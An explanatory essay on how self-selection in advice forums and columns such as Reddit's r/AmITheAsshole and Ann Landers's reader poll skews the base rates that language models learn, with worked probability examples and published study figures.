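# How unrepresentative advice forums shape what language models learn about typical situations

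## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Some of it comes from Reddit's advice forums and newspaper advice columns, where people describe personal problems and others answer. A collection of such text is called an advice corpus. People choose whether to write, so the writers and their problems are not a random sample of the population. The question is how far this self-selection shapes what a model learns about typical situations, meaning how serious they are and what people do about them.

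Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their partner of six years forgot their anniversary, and asks how to respond. They don't mention whether this has happened before, whether the partner apologised, or whether the couple normally celebrates the day. Any useful answer has to assume whether this is a busy person's slip or one more sign of a failing relationship, and whether people in this position usually let it go, talk about it or leave. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned about similar cases.

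### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two main stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text collection from the tokens before it. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the aim as maximising the conditional probability of the next token given its context. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t.

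Given the words "He forgot our anniversary and I", a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the word the writer used becomes a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model's probabilities come to follow the patterns in the training text. If "cried" follows those words more often than "laughed" does in that text, the model will tend to give "cried" a higher probability. The training objective depends only on text, so how often people actually cry over forgotten anniversaries affects it only as far as the text records it.

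Web pages usually make up a large part of the training collection, alongside textbooks, academic papers, code and text that other models generated. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter run on selected material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen key abilities.

Pretraining produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions. Given the message about the anniversary, the model might continue the story in the writer's voice or add a series of invented forum replies, since either could plausibly come next on a web page.

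Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as continuing the same next-word training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A shortcut called direct preference optimization uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check whether someone should forgive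 a forgotten anniversary, so training for personal advice presumably depends more on the example dialogues and the preference judgments.

The training stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training, so post-training is less than 1% of the total. Token counts are a poor guide to how much each stage influences the model, though, because post-training comes last and directly trains how the model answers.

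Sources differ in how much they claim for post-training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to elicit task-specific behaviour from the base model. *From Tokens To Agents* says that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, which often results in misinformation and toxicity. It claims that post-training solves both problems. Even if it does, a reply can be courteous and contain no false statement, yet still rest on a mistaken idea of how often a forgotten anniversary means trouble in the relationship.

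Users interact with a system built around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A chatbot with web access may therefore look up a survey before it answers, though a person who writes in about an anniversary rarely asks it to.

### Base rates and norms

A base rate is how common something is in a given population before one knows anything about the particular case. For example, in an older YouGov poll published as *26% of men admit to not doing enough on Valentine's Day*, 22% of men and 18% of women admitted to forgetting the day entirely. For anniversaries, the gift company Truly Experiences reported that 76% of married people had never forgotten theirs, but this is a marketing survey and deserves little weight. Even a better figure would not be enough, because the user needs a different base rate, which is how often a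 forgotten anniversary comes with a more serious problem.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, showed how much such background information matters with a problem about taxis. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a hit-and-run at night identifies the cab as Green, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the cab was Green as the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other:

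(0.15 / 0.85) × (0.80 / 0.20) = 12 / 17, or a probability of about 41%.

Across three studies, 147 people answered essentially this problem, and their median answer was 80%. They gave the witness's accuracy as their answer and ignored how few cabs are Green.

The same arithmetic applies to the anniversary, here with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of forgotten anniversaries happen in relationships that are in serious trouble. The user adds that the partner has seemed distant lately, a detail that is three times as common in troubled relationships as in sound ones. The odds of serious trouble are then (5 / 95) × 3, a probability of about 14%. If a model has instead learned a base rate of 50%, because half the forgotten anniversaries in its training text came from relationships in serious trouble, the same detail raises the probability to 75%. Both calculations weigh the evidence correctly, but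 they would lead to very different advice. The base rate can affect a chatbot's advice even if the chatbot doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two senses of "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what conduct they approve or disapprove of. The two are easily confused because people often do what they approve of.

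Most people disapprove of littering, which is an injunctive norm. A garage floor covered in wrappers and cigarette butts is a sign that people there litter anyway, which is a descriptive norm. Cialdini and colleagues put handbills under the windscreen wipers of hospital visitors' cars. In a garage that the researchers had strewn with litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in a clean garage. When a passer-by working for the researchers first drew drivers' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, but the researchers had changed the evidence about what people do and how much attention drivers paid to it.

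Advice text contains both kinds of norm. "You should leave him" expresses disapproval of the partner and approval of leaving, while "I sulked for a day and then we went out for dinner" reports what one person did. A hundred replies like the first are good evidence of what the people replying approve of, but very little evidence of how many people leave a partner over an anniversary. A model that learned from those replies could be accurate about what the repliers approve of and still be badly wrong about what people do.

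### Three populations behind the word "typical"

A base rate needs a stated population, but people usually call a situation "typical" without stating one. This is an instance of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect the main rivals to the view that probabilities are frequencies, although many treat it as a fault of that view. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the difficulty of estimating one individual's probability from the difficulties that arise when a system makes predictions about many individuals at once. A chatbot that advises a large public faces the difficulties of predicting for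 many people, while each user cares about their own case.

Three populations matter most for personal advice. The first is the situations people live through, which researchers measure with surveys. Early in 2026 YouGov questioned 1,114 US adult citizens from its volunteer panel and weighted the answers to match the adult citizen population. Among those in relationships, 21% said they argue at least once a week, and another 22% said a few times a month. Another 22% argue less often than a few times a year, including 5% who never do. These figures are imperfect because people forget quarrels or prefer not to admit them, but every kind of couple has some chance of being counted, including those with no problem to describe. Even within this population, the figures depend on which couples are counted. Among unmarried couples who live together, 40% sometimes argue about money, compared with 28%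 of married couples and 9% of serious couples who live apart.

The second population is the situations people post on forums. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) defines the advice genre as "venues dedicated to anonymously seeking advice before an audience", and each part affects what gets posted. The writer has to want advice, be willing to ask strangers for it, and have a story that seems worth an audience's time. A couple who laughed about a forgotten anniversary the same evening have little reason to post about it.

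Situations that users bring to a chatbot form the third population. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) says the internet has reinvented advice-seeking twice, first through forums and then through language models. The second change removed the audience, so a person can ask about something too small, too dull or too embarrassing to post. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 53% of people who use AI for personal matters agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot Claude. About 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations. Search Engine Journal reports that 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT were about relationships or personal reflection.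 The two figures use different units, conversations and messages, and Anthropic notes that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population.

A model can be right about one of these populations and wrong about another. A model that perfectly predicted forum posts about forgotten anniversaries would meet its pretraining objective, but could still overstate the danger for couples at large. The rate among all couples, in turn, may understate the danger for someone who asks a chatbot about a forgotten anniversary, because that person was bothered enough to ask. The most fitting base rate would come from the third population, people who ask chatbots, but it is also the hardest to establish because users give only one side of the story and seldom report how it ended.

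### From the situation to the assistant

An event in someone's life can affect a chatbot's advice through a series of steps. For example, one partner forgets an anniversary, and the other may or may not write about it on a forum. If they do, some readers reply and others vote on the replies, which affects how prominently the site displays them. A developer may later collect the page for a training set, or a filter may remove it. Pretraining on that set produces a base model, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

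Skew can enter, shrink or grow at each step. In the invented example above, 5% of forgotten anniversaries in real life come with serious trouble, which is odds of 1 to 19. If people in serious trouble are nineteen times as likely to post, the odds on the forum are 1 to 1, and half the posts describe serious trouble. If a developer's filter against distressing content then discards half of those posts and none of the others, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and the share drops to a third. At each step that selects text, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' chances of getting through. A strong skew at one step can therefore survive several mild corrections, and two opposite skews can cancel without anyone intending it.

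The share of forum posts in a model's training text doesn't fully determine what the model learns about typical situations. The same training set may include survey reports, psychology textbooks and novels about contented couples, and a base model could draw on any of them when it completes a sentence about an anniversary. Post-training may then change what the assistant tells the user without changing the model's underlying estimate of what is typical.

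Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, followed web text from participation in internet forums through collection to filtering, and argued that current practice favours dominant viewpoints at each step. Their argument concerns whose views the text contains. There is less reason to expect every step to skew the seriousness of personal problems in the same direction, since the people who vote on a forum and the people who filter a training set want different things.

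Researchers can observe some links far better than others. Forum posts and votes are largely public. For a few open models, researchers can also inspect the last links. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares versions of the OLMo and Apertus models that their developers released after each stage of post-training, to show at which stage a change appears. For most of the leading commercial models, the public knows little about the training data or the later stages. The first link is hard to observe because couples who never write about a forgotten anniversary leave no trace on the forum. Researchers can estimate their number only by comparing the forum with another source, such as a survey.

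## Which situations reach an advice forum

An advice forum contains only the problems that people decided to post. The more the likelihood of posting varies between kinds of problems, the more the mix of problems on the forum differs from the mix that people have in their lives.

### How posting changes the mix

The effect of posting follows from writing one probability in two ways. The probability that a problem is of a certain type and also appears on the forum is P(posted | type) × P(type), where the bar means "given". It is also P(type | posted) × P(posted). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(posted) gives:

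P(type | posted) = P(posted | type) × P(type) / P(posted)

Suppose that 5% of relationship problems are severe, and that people post 4% of the severe ones but only 0.5% of the ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, but the posting rates are low enough to be believable. Out of 100,000 problems, 5,000 are severe and produce 200 posts, while 95,000 are ordinary and produce 475. Severe problems make up 200 of the 675 posts, or about 30%, which is about six times their 5% share of all problems.

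Severe problems make up 30% of the forum's posts even though 96% of the people who have them never post, because those people are eight times as likely to post as everyone else. If the forum became ten times as popular, so that people posted 40% of severe problems and 5% of ordinary ones, the share would still be 30%.

Someone who sees only the forum can't infer the 5% from its posts. Severe problems would also make up 30% of posts if they were 30% of all problems and everyone was equally likely to post. They could even be half of all problems, if shame or fear of discovery made people with severe problems less than half as likely to post as everyone else. Text is usually expected to over-represent the unusual, a tendency known as reporting bias, but confirming this for a forum requires an outside source such as a survey.

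### Why more posts do not help

It is tempting to think that a few million posts must average out to something close to the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why they need not. His identity gives the exact error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity varies across the population. For a yes-or-no trait, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the population has the trait. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between having the trait and being in the sample. It is close to zero in a large random sample and positive on a forum where people with severe problems are more likely to post.

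To derive the identity, let G be 1 for a severe problem and 0 for an ordinary one, and let R be 1 if someone posts the problem and 0 if not. The severe share of posts is the average of R × G divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity.

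With ρ = 0.05, f = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points. A trait that half the population has would appear in three quarters of the posts. In this case, a correlation of only 0.05 means that people with the trait are three times as likely to post as people without it (1.5% against 0.5%). A random sample of four people would have a typical error of about the same size.

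The number of posts affects the result only through f. Collecting ten years of posts instead of one leaves f roughly the same, because the posts come from ten years of problems. Even when f rises, the error may not fall. In the example of the increasingly popular forum, f rises from 0.7% to 7%, but ρ also rises, from about 0.09 to 0.30, and the two changes cancel exactly. The skew shrinks only if people who used to keep quiet start posting at a rate closer to that of the others, or if someone reweights the posts using outside information about who is missing.

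Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump, a tenth of the size used above. Even so, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng warned of a paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be tiny.

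The identity assumes that each record is accurate. A forum post gives one side of a quarrel, so any distortion in the poster's account adds to the error. The identity also concerns averages, and a language model doesn't compute an average over posts. The identity therefore describes how misleading the evidence in the corpus can be, but doesn't measure its effect on a model.

### The Ann Landers poll

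Advice columns had this problem long before Reddit. In 1975 the American columnist Ann Landers asked her readers whether they would have children if they had it to do over again, and 70% of those who replied said no. Econlib (2008) puts the number of replies at over 10,000, while a page from Trinity University puts it at roughly 50,000. Either would be a very large sample for an opinion poll.

In 1976 *Newsday* published a national survey on the same question. According to First Things' *Parenthood Wins Hands Down*, the Research Analysis Corporation asked roughly 1,400 parents whether they would have children if they could choose again. This time 91% said yes and 7% said no. Research assistants later found the original article at the Library of Congress. *Parents and Buyer's Remorse*, which reports the find, confirms the 91% and gives some of the breakdowns. Regret was more common among parents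 under 25 (15%) and those with low incomes (13%), but the highest figure it gives for any group is 19%.

In the survey, 7 parents regretted having children for every 91 who did not. Among the replies to Landers, the ratio was 70 to 30. If her readers were like the surveyed parents, those who regretted having children must have been about thirty times as likely to write in as those who did not.

Write-in polls do not always attract the unhappy. When *Good Housekeeping* asked its readers whether they would have children again, 95% said yes, Econlib reports, close to the 94% that the *Kansas City Star* found in a random sample of local residents. The columnist Lane (2018), in *Parents Who Would Do It All Over Again*, got a similar result from her own readers. About 90% of the parents who replied said they would do it again.

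Random samples have given much steadier results. IPOL (2026), a University of Iowa project, recovered a 1981 poll of 1,011 Iowans from old records. About 2% said they would have no children if they were starting over. When the project repeated the question in 2026, it found more regret among respondents with one child, 10.5% of whom would now have none, but that is still far below 70%.

The same question drew very different selections of respondents in different publications, which makes an advice corpus hard to correct. A correction that worked for Landers's column would have made the *Good Housekeeping* figure less accurate. Forums also differ in what they invite people to write about, so there is little reason to expect one correction to suit them all.

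### Moral dilemmas on Reddit and in a representative sample

The most direct comparison between a Reddit forum and the public uses r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) started with 509,230 posts. Cleaning the data and dropping posts with fewer than five comments left 369,161, written between 2018 and 2021.

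The researchers listed 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises, rudeness and unintended harm. Participants labelled 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on those labels sorted the rest. One post could belong to several types. The most common type, found in 44.2% of posts, was what the researchers call a relational transgression, meaning that someone did something the other person in a relationship disapproved of. Overreacting to someone's behaviour was second, at 35.7%.

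For comparison, the team recruited 550 people, matched to the US census, and asked each to describe a personal experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. They excluded 40 answers that were too short or written by ChatGPT, leaving 510. Other participants then sorted these stories into the same 29 types and judged how wrong the writer had been.

The two sources were broadly similar. Across the 29 types, frequency on Reddit correlated with frequency in the representative sample at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The team had predicted at least 0.4 before collecting the data. Condemnation correlated at 0.68, so the types that drew the most negative verdicts on Reddit also tended to get the harshest ratings in the sample. Three kinds of relationship dilemma were among the four most common types in both sources. But the most common type in the representative sample,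 unintended harm, was not the most common on Reddit, where it appeared in only 22.9% of posts.

Yudkin and colleagues conclude that the dilemmas on r/AmITheAsshole reflect those in real life. This is well supported as a claim about subject matter. People on the forum mostly worry about the same kinds of thing as other Americans, and a model that learned from it which subjects cause moral doubt would be roughly right.

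The correlation is weaker evidence about base rates, because it can be high even when the percentages are quite different. Frequencies of 10%, 20% and 40% on a forum correlate perfectly with 20%, 25% and 35% in the population. Privacy violations, for example, appeared in 2.3% of Reddit posts but in more than 10% of the stories from the representative sample. Some of that gap may come from the sorting, since people sorted the stories and a model sorted most of the posts.

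The correlation also doesn't measure severity. A missed phone call and a cancelled wedding can each count as one broken promise. If the forum attracted only the worst tenth of cases of every type, the relative frequencies of the 29 types and the correlation would stay the same, but the typical post would be far more serious than the typical event. To detect this, someone would have to rate the seriousness of stories from both sources on the same scale.

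The wording of the question also limits the comparison. Participants described a time when they worried that they were in the wrong, which is also what r/AmITheAsshole asks for. Both sets of stories therefore leave out quarrels in which the writer never doubted their own conduct, including some of the worst situations. For example, someone whose partner mistreats them may have no reason to mention it in answer to such a question. Each participant also supplied only one story, however often they had such worries, so the sample can't show how common these dilemmas are in anyone's life.

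This forum may draw most heavily on situations between the trivial and the severe, where the facts are dramatic enough to tell but unclear enough to argue about. Yudkin and colleagues point out that everyday dilemmas are uncertain by definition, so their data probably exclude egregious harm. Someone who has done something plainly terrible doesn't need strangers to settle the matter, and neither does someone who forgot to buy milk. The researchers' five-comment rule narrowed their data further by removing posts that hardly anyone discussed.

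### Relationship posts and the prevalence of abuse

Partners who mistreat people are a much more common subject on r/relationships, where users ask strangers about their relationships. *Dirty laundry* (Entwistle, Horn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 184,631 posts about romantic relationships, written over about 12 years. It included only users who had posted there once, so that a few prolific writers would not dominate. A training corpus has no such rule, so it may give prolific writers more weight.

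Users of the forum usually put their age and gender in the title, and the researchers could identify both for 80% of the posts. The mean age was 24, and more than half of the writers were between 18 and 24. Couples who seek professional help are on average 38 to 41. If a model's training data about relationships came mainly from this forum, it would include a great deal about early dating and much less about twenty-year marriages.

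Men wrote 54.6% of the posts. Entwistle and colleagues contrast this with therapy, where it is usually women who seek help, and suggest that anonymity makes asking easier for men. But they acknowledge that Reddit as a whole has more men than women. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$!!* (Cannon, Crouse and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about two to one. If that ratio held over the whole period, women on Reddit were about 1.7 times as likely as men to post on r/relationships, despite the forum's slight male majority.

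Cannon and colleagues themselves found more women than men in about a thousand of the top posts from a single month. The difference might come from the period, repeat posters or which posts readers vote for. Whatever the cause, the make-up of the posters in a dataset can depend on which of the forum's posts a developer collects.

Entwistle and colleagues identified 25 themes in the posts by grouping words that often occur together. The average post contained 2.8 themes, and the most common was heartache. An abuse theme appeared in 12.1% of posts, compared with 1.3% of couples in an earlier study of people seeking professional help. Communication problems were less common on the forum, at 18% compared with 27.2% in the earlier study.

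The researchers argue that their figures are closer to real life than figures from therapy. Their main evidence is a World Health Organization estimate that about 13% of surveyed women had experienced some form of abuse by a partner in the previous 12 months. The forum's figure is similar, at 12.1%, but the two percentages measure different things.

The survey figure is a share of all the women surveyed, including those with no relationship problems. The forum figure is a share of posts by men and women who wanted help with a relationship. If abuse were equally common in both groups, people suffering abuse would be no more likely to ask for help on the forum than people in happy relationships. That could be true, since fear and shame keep many victims quiet, but it would be surprising, and it wouldn't show that the forum is free of selection. What counts as abuse also differs between the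 two figures. A post can contain the abuse theme because the writer mentions a violent former partner, and the count may miss a victim who describes controlling behaviour without using the usual words.

The match also depends on the choice of survey. According to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figure that the researchers cite earlier in the same paper, 5 to 6% of the general US population experienced abuse or violence by a partner in the past year. At face value, the forum's share is about twice that, which would mean that people suffering abuse are roughly 2.4 times as likely as others to post.

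Neither survey measures how common abuse is among people with a relationship problem. Suppose that 30% of people have a problem in a given year that they might ask strangers about, and that this group includes everyone who suffers abuse. If 5.5% of all people suffer abuse, then about 18% of those with a problem do. The forum's 12.1% would then be too high an estimate for the whole population and too low for people with a problem. The 30% is a guess, so the example shows only that both errors can occur at once.

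The study shows that the cases seen in therapy are also a selected sample, and that they differ greatly from those on the forum. Replacing forum posts with counsellors' case notes would skew a model differently, and the skew might well be worse on abuse.

### What people bring to chatbots

Like the Landers poll, one ranking of how people use AI relies on what people chose to share. Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* summarises an article of the same title that Zao-Sanders (2026) wrote for *Harvard Business Review*. The article ranks uses of AI by how often they appear in nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and therapy comes first. But in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT messages, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap most likely exists because people find an emotional conversation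 with a chatbot more worth posting about than a request to tidy up an email.

Records of conversations are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that people mostly seek advice about subjects other than relationships. Anthropic found that health and wellness made up 27% of the conversations in which users sought personal guidance from Claude, and careers 26%. Personal finance made up 11%, about the same as relationships. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) separated conversations by the role users gave the chatbot. Health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%) were the most common topics when users treated it as an adviser. In conversations where it was a companion, roleplay was the most common, followed by mental health at 24.3%.

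The largest groups of posts on r/AmITheAsshole concern family (21%), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). Few people attend more than a handful of weddings in a year, so weddings presumably rank this high more because they cause quarrels than because they take up much of people's lives. People post questions about symptoms or savings on other forums and for other reasons, so evidence about relationship posts may not apply to those questions.

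The share of each topic also varies by country and age. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) classified 5.4% of ChatGPT conversations in Pakistan and 11.6% in Brazil as health-related. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, younger users concentrated on education and programming, while older users turned more to finance and religion.

ChatGPT's users have resembled Reddit's advice-seekers in age. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 study, reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages. But the user base is changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that growth spread across age groups in the first quarter of the year and that users with typically feminine names now account for over half of usage. These measures are rough because OpenAI knows ages only from users who state them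 and guesses gender from first names (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

Asking a chatbot can also become a habit in a way that posting on a forum rarely does. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. The group was small and used chatbots heavily, so the public may ask less often. Few people have a crisis several times a week, so much of what the frequent users ask about is probably fairly ordinary.

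Suppose that 5% of relationship problems are severe, as assumed earlier, and that people take 40% of severe problems and 15% of ordinary ones to a chatbot. These rates are as invented as the forum's, but they reflect how easy it is to ask a chatbot. By the selection formula, severe problems would then make up about 12% of those brought to the chatbot. A model that had absorbed the forum's 30% would overestimate the danger in its users' problems, and even one that had somehow learned the true 5% would slightly underestimate it.

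## Who answers, and which answers rise to the top

Most people who read an advice forum never write on it, so the replies under a post come from a small part of the readership. Other readers' votes then determine which replies are easiest to find.

### A few people write most of the text

Participation inequality means that a small share of an online community's members writes most of its content. Under the best-known version, the 90-9-1 rule, 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write nearly everything. It spread in digital marketing as a rule of thumb with little evidence behind it. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) tested it on free support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. The forums' 63,990 registered members wrote 578,349 posts over periods of four to eleven years.

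The most active 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and the remaining 90% wrote 1.7%. This is close to the rule, but the smoking forum supplied 89% of all the posts, so the totals mostly reflect that forum. On the other three forums, the top 1% wrote between 59% and 63% of the posts.

The rule also overstates how many members are silent. Among members, 19.4% wrote at least once, nearly twice the 10% that the rule implies. About 6,000 of these writers were in the bottom 90%, whom Van Mierlo calls "lurkers", and they averaged fewer than two posts each. But anyone could read the forums without registering, so the share of all readers who wrote must have been lower than 19.4%.

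A formula from survey research measures how much this concentration reduces the variety of voices. It divides the square of the total number of posts by the sum of the squares of each person's post count, which gives the number of equally active writers who would produce the same concentration. For van Mierlo's forums, that number is at most about 1,170. If opinions differ between people but stay fairly constant within each person, the forums' more than half a million posts contain no more independent opinion than 1,170 equally active people would supply.

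A few heavy contributors skew a forum's content only if they differ from everyone else. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* (Li, Vaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups on two British forums for people with asthma and other lung conditions. Between 60% and 70% of registered users never posted. The most active 1%, 33 people on one forum and 198 on the other, started more than a third of all threads.

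These heavy contributors were also more encouraging. When another user opened a thread on the asthma forum with a negative post, 61% of the heavy contributors' replies were positive, versus 50% of other users' replies. On the second forum the figures were about 65% and 57%. The percentages are rough, because the researchers scored the posts with a language model trained to recognise sentiment in tweets about COVID-19. Still, participation inequality evidently doesn't have to make a forum harsher, since its effect depends on who the regulars are.

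Figures for Reddit are less exact. *Carefully Using 'Big-but-Intimate Data'* (Reagle, 2026) estimates that forums such as r/relationship_advice and r/AmITheAsshole contain the problems of tens of thousands of people, discussed by hundreds of thousands and read by millions. In August 2019, a journalist worked with r/AmITheAsshole's moderators to survey its readers, and reported the results in VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*. Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented there, 32% had commented in the past, 14% commented sometimes and 3.6% commented frequently. People who fill in a survey about a forum are probably keener on it than most of its readers, so the true share of silent readers is likely higher.

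More people write the most popular replies than the 90-9-1 rule might suggest. The forum awards a point to whoever writes the top-voted comment in a thread. About 114,000 people have earned at least one point, and only about 13,000 of them have earned five or more, though Reagle counts five people with at least 1,000 points.

### Who the readers are

Even a large group of commenters can come from a narrow part of the population. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of US adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. Pew switched from telephone interviews to mainly web and postal surveys between those years, which may account for some of the rise. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and Democratic. About four in ten college graduates use the site, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less.

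The readers of a particular forum can differ from Reddit's users as a whole. In the survey of r/AmITheAsshole, 63% of respondents were women and just under 70% had never married. About 77% were between 18 and 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older. More than 80% were white, and 68% lived in North America. If these figures are roughly right, most of the people who might comment on a married couple's quarrel have never been married.

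However, the survey is itself a volunteer sample. More than 15,000 people completed it, but they were only about 1.5% of the forum's users, and as with the Landers poll, a large number of replies does not make the sample representative. VICE notes that women are typically more likely than men to complete surveys, and one of the moderators suspected that the angry teenage boys he often dealt with were less likely to take part. The finding that most users are women is therefore less certain than the finding that they tend to be young, which fits what Pew found for Reddit generally.

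Although most Reddit users are men, *She's Reddit* (2018) estimated that about 53% of commenters on r/relationships were women. Entwistle and colleagues found that slightly more than half of those who post there were men, so the people who answer may differ a little from those who ask.

None of these figures describes the voters. Reddit shows a comment's score but not who voted on it, and readers who never write can still vote. Voters' motives may matter as much as their age or gender. In the survey, 43% of respondents said they visited r/AmITheAsshole mainly because they enjoyed privately considering moral scenarios, and 39% said they did so mainly because the posts were entertaining. Only 2.7% came mainly to help the person who had posted. Presumably an audience like this rewards a sharp or satisfying reply more than a cautious one.

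### How many replies become one answer

On Reddit's advice forums, any user can vote a reply up or down. The highest-scoring reply then counts as the most helpful, according to *TuringAdvice* (2020), which compared advice from language models with advice from Reddit. *When AI Gives Advice* adopted the same standard, using the top-rated comment as its "best" human answer.

Voting can make a divided readership look united. Suppose a thread has two replies, "leave him" and "talk to him", and each reader votes for the one they prefer. If 60% of readers prefer "leave him", it ranks first about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. Someone who read only the top replies to many threads with 101 voters would see almost no support for talking, although 40% of readers favoured it in each one.

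The number of people who see a thread therefore matters, and it varies widely. Among the top posts that Cannon and colleagues collected, those on r/AmITheAsshole averaged 540 comments and a score of 4,430, while those on r/relationships averaged 34 comments and a score of 87. In smaller threads, chance and a few enthusiastic voters can have more influence on which reply ranks first.

Real voters are also not independent, because they see replies in an order that depends on earlier votes. Everyone who comes later can see an early reply, and each vote helps keep it near the top. In records from r/AmITheAsshole for the winter of 2022–23, the eventual top comment appeared 14.5 minutes after the post on average, even though a typical post drew 140 comments. This doesn't prove that speed causes success, since early replies may win partly because experienced commenters are quick and write good replies,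 but a reply that took two hours to think through evidently starts at a disadvantage.

Moderators also shape the answers. They can delete posts and comments and ban users, and each forum has its own rules about what a reply may contain. On r/offmychest, where people unburden themselves, comments must support the person who posted. Moderators of r/legaladvice close discussions after about 12 hours because they expect good answers to have arrived by then. Under the rules of r/AmITheAsshole, commenters' main task is "to assign blame and pass judgment", and stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence are not allowed. The same quarrel could therefore receive sympathy on one forum and a ruling on another, even if readers of both privately think the same about it.

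Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole rule with an abbreviation, such as NTA for "not the asshole". According to Reagle, a bot tallies the comments after 18 hours and attaches a single verdict to the post. A thread in which 55% of commenters sided with the writer can get the same label as one in which 95% did. For users who want to see the disagreement, a bot on a separate forum, r/AITAFiltered, collects threads in which no verdict won more than 70%.

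Awarding points for top comments may narrow the range of opinions further. A commenter who wants points has to guess what the crowd will like and write it quickly, so they have little reason to post an unusual view, even a thoughtful one.

### Why most posters are "not the asshole"

Between November 2022 and early April 2023, r/AmITheAsshole's bot recorded verdicts on about 42,000 posts. It labelled 72% of them "not the asshole" and 16% "asshole". For another 5% the verdict was that nobody was at fault, for 4% that everybody was, and for 2% that commenters wanted more information. Over the same period, moderators took about ten actions, including removals and bans, for every verdict.

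The 72% doesn't measure how often people in quarrels are in the right. "Not the asshole" means that the other side was at fault, since there is a separate label for quarrels in which nobody was. When exactly one of the two people in a quarrel is at fault, half of the people involved are in the right. Yet when the verdict blamed only one side, it cleared the writer 82% of the time, which is odds of about 4.5 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 among everyone involved.

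Part of the gap probably comes from who posts. People who feel unfairly accused have good reason to ask strangers to judge, while those who know they behaved badly have little to gain from asking. So posters might actually be in the right more often than the people they quarrel with. Some posts also describe one person's conflict with a whole family or group of friends, and the figure of one half doesn't apply to those.

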